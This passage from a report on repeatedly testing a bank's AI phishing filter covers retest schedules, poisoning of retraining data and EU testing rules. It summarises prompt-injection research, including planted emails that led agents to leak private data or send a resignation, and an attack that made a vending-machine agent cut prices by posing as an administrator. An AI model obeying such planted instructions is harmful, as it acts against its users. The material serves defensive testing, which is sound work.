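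Under the AI Act, an exit report becomes public only if the company and the authority both agree. Confidentiality is sensible because publishing an unrepaired weakness would help criminals. But companies will tend to agree to publication when the results are flattering, and buyers who see only the successes will think products leaving a sandbox are safer than they are. A reasonable compromise would be to decide before the test what the company will publish: the kinds of attack, the number of attempts, both error rates and the weaknesses it has repaired. Working attacks and unrepaired weaknesses would stay secret.

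Marcelin also suggests that companies might choose the country with the least demanding sandbox. The AI Act gives them a reason to, because participation in one member state's sandbox has the same legal effect in all the others. An exit report based on 50 old deepfakes could therefore carry the same formal weight as one based on months of adaptive attacks. So far this is a prediction. Only Spain's sandbox was working in August 2025, so companies had little choice.

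On 4 December 2026, EU governments agreed on a recommendation that sets common principles for regulatory sandboxes of all kinds and minimum elements for a shared framework (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the Commission's original proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up and build a shared culture of innovation. That may well help companies that work in several countries. But the recommendation isn't binding, and it asks states to keep the administrative burden low, which a state could use to justify a lighter test. The implementing act will be binding and could do more if its final version sets a minimum for attack testing, though the draft leaves operational safeguards largely to each authority.

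Buyers can limit the damage themselves by judging a product by its test results rather than by the sandbox it was tested in. Whichever country's authority runs the sandbox, the bank tells its supplier that it will join a sandbox application only if an outside red team attacks the app with both kinds of fake and the bank receives the full results.

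## Repeating the tests after release

Suppose the bank releases version 4.2 of its phishing filter in January. The supplier retrains the model every month, so by February the bank is using a filter that no red team has attacked. Suppliers often promise "continuous" testing, but the term can mean anything from a yearly exercise to a script that runs every night. The bank needs to test the filter after changes and on fixed dates, and to send a few harmless test attacks through the live mail system each day.

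### What should trigger a test

| What changed | Example | What the bank tests |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier's monthly retraining | Stored attacks, recent phishing and harmless mail, before the new version goes live |
| Threshold | The bank raises it because the analysts are overloaded | Both error rates at the new setting |
| Data feed | A new mail gateway rewrites links before the filter reads them | Attacks sent through the whole mail system |
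| Powers | The filter may now delete messages without an analyst | The damage that a wrong verdict can do |
| Known threat | Criminals start to send phishing as calendar invitations | New variants of that attack, on a copy |

A new threshold is the easiest change to test. The bank has stored the score of every test message, so it can recount the results without resending any messages. A change in the data feed is easier to overlook because the filter's version number stays the same. If the new gateway replaces every link with its own address, the filter can no longer use the original addresses, which are among its best clues.

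Upgrading the language model calls for a new test as much as any other change does. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, report that Google DeepMind has attacked successive versions of its Gemini model since early 2024. The model became far more capable in that time, but its resistance to prompt injection did not improve as much, and versions that followed instructions better were sometimes easier to attack. The owner of an AI security analyst should therefore not assume that a newer language model resists attacks until it has withstood the old ones and some new ones. Woolslayer, in *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*, also recommends retesting after adding tools or connections to other systems.

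These triggers work only if the bank learns about the change. Its contract should require the supplier to announce each update and give it a version number. As a check, the bank can score the same 1,000 messages every night. An unchanged system gives the same scores each time, so any difference reveals an unannounced change.

### Harmless attacks in the live system

A few dozen extra misses would not be noticeable in the number of alarms, so the bank also sends 20 simulated phishing messages each day from outside addresses to test inboxes on the live system. Their links lead to a page that records the visit but does not request any information.

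The filter has held these messages before, so a delivery means something has broken. Suppose one of the bank's ten mail servers stops passing messages to the filter. If each test message has a one in ten chance of going through that server, 20 messages have an 88% chance of exposing the fault on the first day. Half of the messages stay the same from week to week so that changes are easy to spot. The bank rewrites the other half so that the filter can't pass just by having learned the old ones. It also keeps all of the test messages out of the training data and the daily statistics.

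A perfect score on these messages shows only that the filter is running and still stops familiar attacks. New attacks need testers.

### A one-year schedule

| When | Test | What calls for action |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 20 test attacks on the live system; 1,000 fixed messages scored again | A delivered test attack, or a score that changed without notice |
| Every week | Analysts read 200 delivered messages that scored just below the threshold | More phishing than in a usual week |
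| Every month, before the retrained version goes live | Regression suite, 1,000 recent phishing messages and a week of recorded harmless mail | A repaired weakness reopens, or an error rate breaks its limit |
| March and September | One tester and an AI model attack a copy for two weeks, in 50 campaigns | Any new kind of attack that works |
| June | Poisoning test with false reports; rehearsal of the return to an older version | The retrained copy breaks a limit, or the return takes over an hour |
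| November | Full test with 200 campaigns and new outside testers | More successful campaigns than the pass mark allows |
| December | Review of the threat model, the catalogues and the stored attacks | A criminal method that no test covers |

The analysts read messages near the threshold because a random sample would rarely include a missed phishing message. With about 17 missed phishing messages among a million delivered ones, a random sample of 200 would have a 0.3% chance of containing at least one.

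The March and September tests are meant to find new weaknesses, since they are too small to show a trend. If 9 of 50 campaigns succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 10% to 31%. That range includes the 17.5% from the first test, but also rates that would mean the filter had become much worse.

If November's success rate has risen from 17.5% to 30%, the cause may be a weaker filter or better attackers. The bank can separate the two by keeping a copy of version 4.2 and having the new testers attack it as well. If they succeed about 30% of the time against both versions, the filter hasn't deteriorated, but it is no longer good enough for the attackers it faces.

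### From finding to fix

In March, a tester gets a phishing message past the filter by formatting it as a calendar invitation. The bank and the supplier then go through eight steps.

1. They reproduce the failure on a copy with the same version and threshold, and remove one feature of the message at a time until the filter holds it. The filter turns out to read the text correctly but to score it too low, so the fault is in the model.
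2. They rate the weakness by the damage it allows, the skill it takes and whether criminals already use it. An invitation can reach a payments clerk and takes no skill, so the bank sets a deadline of one day for a stopgap and 30 days for a repair.
3. They repair it, starting with the stopgap. A simple rule holds every invitation that contains a link and comes from an unknown sender. It stops about 100 harmless invitations a day, which raises the number of held messages from about 1,380 to 1,480, just within what the analysts can check. Meanwhile the supplier retrains the model on examples.
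4. They rerun the regression suite, to check that the new version still holds every attack that earlier repairs had stopped.
5. They test new variants that the supplier has never seen.
6. They check false alarms, on invitations as well as on mail in general. If the new version wrongly held 5% of 2,000 harmless invitations a day, the overall false alarm rate would rise by only 0.01 percentage points, but 100 meetings a day would go missing.
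7. They release the new version in stages, first as a shadow copy, then for 5% of inboxes, then for everyone.
8. They keep a way back. The old version, its threshold and its settings stay ready for use, and the stopgap rule stays on until the new version has run everywhere for two weeks. Otherwise, a return to the old version would reopen the weakness.

A staged release is better at catching false alarms than missed attacks. In a day, 5% of inboxes receive about 50,000 messages, of which the filter should wrongly hold about 20. If the new version doubled that rate, the analysts would see about 40 and probably notice. If the detection rate fell from 98% to 90%, the filter would miss five phishing messages instead of one, and nobody would see them unless a recipient complained. The bank therefore has to establish the detection rate in the earlier steps.

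Each entry in the regression suite records the attack, its date, the version it beat and the repair that stopped it. The suite also needs harmless messages that the filter once held by mistake. Unrepaired weaknesses go on a separate list, because staff soon ignore a test that fails every month. The bank reports results by kind of attack, because a combined total that includes 300 failed invitations would make it easy to miss three other attacks that have started to work again.

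### Tuning to the stored attacks

A supplier who sees the stored attacks can train the filter on them, and the suite then measures little more than whether the filter has memorized them. To prevent this, the bank has its AI model write 300 invitations in six layouts. It gives the supplier the 200 in four of the layouts and keeps the other 100 secret. Suppose the repaired filter misses 2% of the 200 and 35% of the secret 100. The supplier has then fixed only part of the weakness. If the bank had split the 300 at random, both groups would have contained every layout, and the filter would probably have missed about 2% of each.

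Secret attacks become less useful with repeated testing, because a little information about them leaks whenever the supplier learns a result and adjusts the model. The bank therefore moves used attacks into the open suite and writes new ones.

In Google's tests of Gemini, described by Shi and colleagues, the model reads a user's email or calendar, where an attacker has planted text to make it send out private information, such as a passport number. The researchers collected thousands of successful attacks on Gemini 2.0, paired them with safe responses and used the pairs to train Gemini 2.5. They then replayed 1,799 stored attacks, and the success rate fell from 92% against Gemini 2.0 to 18% against Gemini 2.5.

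The researchers also let three automated attacks adapt to the new model. In TAP, a language model writes many versions of a text and drops the unpromising ones. Actor-Critic refines a text according to a score. Beam Search adds strings of random-looking characters to a text. The table shows how often the best text from each attack succeeded.

| Scenario | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
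| Send an email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Create a calendar event | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The training almost eliminated successful Beam Search attacks but did much less against attacks in ordinary language. Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%, which is the average fall in percentage points across the six rows. An attacker, however, would pick the best method. The highest success rate of any method fell by 46 points in the email scenario but by only 5 in the calendar scenario, which used a tool missing from the training data.

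The stored attacks used five tools that the training had also left out, so they were not simply copies of the training data. Their weakness was that the researchers had written them to beat the previous model. The bank's own suite may have the same weakness, since it consists entirely of attacks on older versions.

Stored attacks are still useful alongside adaptive ones. In an earlier experiment, the researchers tried three attacks on each of eight defences for Gemini 2.0. The adaptive version did worse than the stored one in eight of the 24 combinations, perhaps because some defences gave the attacker confusing feedback without being any stronger. The safest approach is to run both and report the higher success rate.

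Adding a second layer of defense helped more than training alone. When the researchers placed a warning after the outside text, telling the model not to reveal private information, TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. The warning might hinder users who want to share such information, and the researchers suspect that it is too closely fitted to their simple scenarios, in which the attacker needs only one extra action. They also tested the model without the further safeguards in Google's products.

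### Google's loop since then

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google now handles new attacks on the Gemini features in products such as Gmail and Docs. Google keeps one catalogue of attacks from human red teams, automated attackers, outside researchers and public reports. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether it is already in the catalogue, classify it and assign it to someone. A program then generates variants of the attack for training and testing. Google can quickly change settings that block a link or a chain of actions, but retraining takes longer. Finally, Google simulates attacks on the whole product with the new defence on and off to measure how much the defence contributes.

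This is close to the bank's eight steps, and the comparison with and without the defence is worth copying. But Gavish gives no attack success rates, so readers can't judge how well the loop works. Google keeps some of the generated variants out of training, though Gavish doesn't explain how Google divides them. If variants of the same attack appear in both the training data and the test, the test will be too easy, as in the bank's random split.

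### Retraining on data that an attacker can influence

The supplier retrains the filter on phishing that staff report, so anyone who can file reports can influence what it learns. Suppose staff file 3,000 reports a month and a criminal uses a stolen account to file 100 false ones, about 3% of the total. If all 100 concern invoices from one company, and staff have filed just 40 genuine reports about similar invoices, 71% of the reports about such invoices are false. The retrained filter may start to hold every invoice from that company. At 50 invoices a day, this would raise the bank's false alarm rate from 0.04% to 0.045%, still within its limit of 0.05%. The filter would therefore pass the monthly test even though the company's invoices were going unpaid.

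An attacker may be able to corrupt the training data without filing any reports. If the training treats delivered mail as harmless unless someone reports it, unreported phishing trains the filter to miss similar messages. Of the 17 phishing messages that version 4.2 misses each day, staff might report seven. The other ten, about 300 a month, would enter the training data labeled as harmless. They are a tiny share of 30 million messages, but they may be the only examples of a new style of attack.

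To reduce the risk, the bank can have an analyst confirm reports before they count and limit each account to five a month without a second check. This limit cuts the 100 false reports in the threat model to five. The bank can also keep a reference set of messages with labels it trusts, which outsiders can't add to, and use it to compare the old and new versions of the model by sender and type of message. The supplier must keep old training data as well as old models. If the bank discovered poisoning in June and restored only May's model, the next retraining would use the bad data again.

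All this slows the filter's response to new attacks, and a supplier may object that criminals change their methods within days. It is better to handle urgent changes with rules written by people and train the model more slowly on checked data.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a faster loop for an agent that uses a web browser on the user's behalf. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack this agent. The attacker proposes a text, and a simulator runs the agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the text several times before submitting it. OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outside attackers because they can't see the agent's reasoning.

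In one case, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on the newly found kind of attack and released it to all users. OpenAI also uses such findings to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model, and imitates techniques it sees real attackers use.

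The evidence from December 2025 is thin because OpenAI did not publish attack success rates from before and after the update. The company did report that the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red team's work or in outside reports, which is a good reason to use such an attacker.

It published many more in July 2026, with a stronger attacker called GPT-Red. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes training the attacker against several defending models at once, while those models learned to resist it. In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. The bank could apply this lesson cheaply by letting its AI attacker practise on several versions of the filter.

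OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the GPT-Red attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios from an earlier contest, compared with 13% for human participants. The target was GPT-5.1, an older model. Part of the gap probably comes from practice on the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the human participants when it had to submit an attack untested, and much better when it could test attacks first. Wallace and colleagues also note that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

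OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, then measured the result in several ways:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% succeeded |
| GPT-Red in the contest's scenarios | Under 4% succeeded |
| Attacks written by people for the contest | None succeeded, after a correction to one grade |
| One class that had beaten GPT-5.1 over 95% of the time | Under 10% succeeded |
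| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and kinds of task left out of training | The model resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the set |

The first row alone makes the problem look solved. The last row is the most informative, because the researchers trained the model on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also excluded one dataset from each area, and all of agentic coding, from the training. Grading errors account for some of the remaining failures, but probably not most.

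OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train GPT-5.6 and as the main way to test it, so the low attack success rates partly reflect the model's familiarity with GPT-Red's style. Testing with attacks held back from training reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, and an independent attacker would provide better evidence. OpenAI also checked that GPT-5.6 hadn't become safer just by refusing more, and reports no loss of normal abilities.

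GPT-Red also attacked one live system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The price attack worked by imitating a trusted administrator. Attacks developed on a copy can therefore work in production, whether the copy is used by the bank's testers or by criminals who buy the same filter.

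### Bug bounties and incident reports

A bug bounty pays outsiders who find a weakness and report it privately. Google's bounty covers prompt injection, and Gavish says the company also invites some researchers to attack features before release. The bank ruled out a public contest, but it can invite vetted researchers to send messages to a test inbox. It should also publish instructions telling anyone else how to report a weakness, which systems they may test, and by when they will get an answer. In the same instructions, the bank should promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules.

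The bank should pay for each new kind of attack, not each message that gets through, or it will receive hundreds of variants of one trick. As with a contest, few reports may mean only that skilled attackers didn't take part.

Incidents provide the most realistic tests, because the attacks have already worked on someone. The bank can use phishing messages that its own filter missed and ask the supplier for those reported by other customers. Before storing a real message, staff remove personal data and replace the harmful link. They then send the cleaned copy to the filter version that missed the original. If that version now holds the copy, the cleaning has removed whatever let the original through, and the copy is useless as a test.

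### Threat-led tests of banks

Large banks in the EU must also undergo tests whose timing they don't fully control. Article 26 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires selected financial institutions to undergo a threat-led test at least every three years. Article 27 sets requirements for the testers. Most institutions follow TIBER-EU, a framework that the European Central Bank first published in 2018. It explains how to meet the binding requirements in DORA and its technical standards.

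The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) divides a test into three phases:

| Phase | What happens |
|---|---|
| Preparation | The bank forms a small control team, assesses the risks, defines the scope and hires outside specialists; a test manager appointed by the authority approves the scope |
| Testing | One firm studies the bank's likely attackers and proposes scenarios; a red team turns them into a plan and attacks live systems |
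| Closure | Attackers and defenders write reports, replay the attack step by step and work on it together; the bank draws up a repair plan |

The defenders must not know about the test until the active attack is over, unless the test manager agrees to tell them. Under the European Commission's *RTS on threat-led penetration testing* (2025), the testers base their attacks on the agreed scope and the intelligence report. The active attack lasts at least 12 weeks, according to an unofficial guide, DORA TLPT's *DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full*. The red team then has four weeks to write its report, and the defenders' report and joint exercises follow within ten weeks of the attack's end. The total is about five months, not counting preparation and intelligence work.

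The ECB's guide covers the people, processes and technology behind a bank's critical functions, though it doesn't mention AI defences by name. If the phishing filter protects the staff who make payments, it belongs in the scope like any other defence. The guide also tells banks to consider including their technology suppliers, which would fill a gap in the bank's own plan. Poisoning is harder to include because the contract with the testers must forbid uncontrolled changes to data, so a test of false reports is better done on a copy.

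Even when the filter is in scope, the bank learns little about its error rates from the test. The red team may send only a handful of phishing messages. If the filter blocks them all, the control team can give the testers access to the network so that they can test the rest of the defence. The bank might finish with three blocked messages, far too few to estimate how often phishing messages get past the filter.

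The supplier would also retrain the model about three times over the 12 weeks, so the testers should record which version produced each result. Freezing the model would make the results easier to interpret, but it would make the test less realistic and might alert the defenders.

| | Continuous testing | Threat-led test |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Has a change weakened the filter? | Could a capable attacker reach a critical function? |
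| Frequency | Daily to yearly | At least every three years |
| Attempts | Hundreds or thousands | A few scenarios, each in depth |
| Defenders | Usually know | Don't know |
| Result | Error rates and repaired weaknesses | An account of one campaign, a repair plan and an attestation |

The attestation confirms that the bank followed the rules of the test, not that its defences passed. The ECB stresses that the bank is supposed to learn from the exercise. The supplier will produce about 36 versions of the filter in three years, so a threat-led test can't replace the bank's monthly tests. But the bank can turn each step of the red team's attack into a simulation and add it to the regression suite. Long before the next threat-led test, it can then check whether it has applied the lessons.

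### What else the rules ask for

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to test them with simulated attacks and report serious incidents. It covers the company behind an AI analyst's language model, but not the bank. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime. That data could include the results of simulated attacks, although the article doesn't specifically require such tests. The bank's filter isn't high-risk, so neither article requires anyone to keep testing it with simulated attacks.

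The European standard ETSI EN 304 223, published in late 2025, comes closer. According to Woolslayer, who works for the bug-bounty company HackerOne, it requires developers to test an AI system's security before release and treat major updates as new releases. It also requires a published policy for reporting weaknesses. The standard isn't law, but a buyer can write it into a contract. The bank would still need to define "major update" in the contract, because a supplier could argue that monthly retraining is a minor one.

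Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that the US government's voluntary framework of August 2026 assesses advanced models before release to see how well they can carry out cyberattacks. The framework doesn't test defences. If the results become public, the bank can use them when it updates the attacker in its threat model each December.
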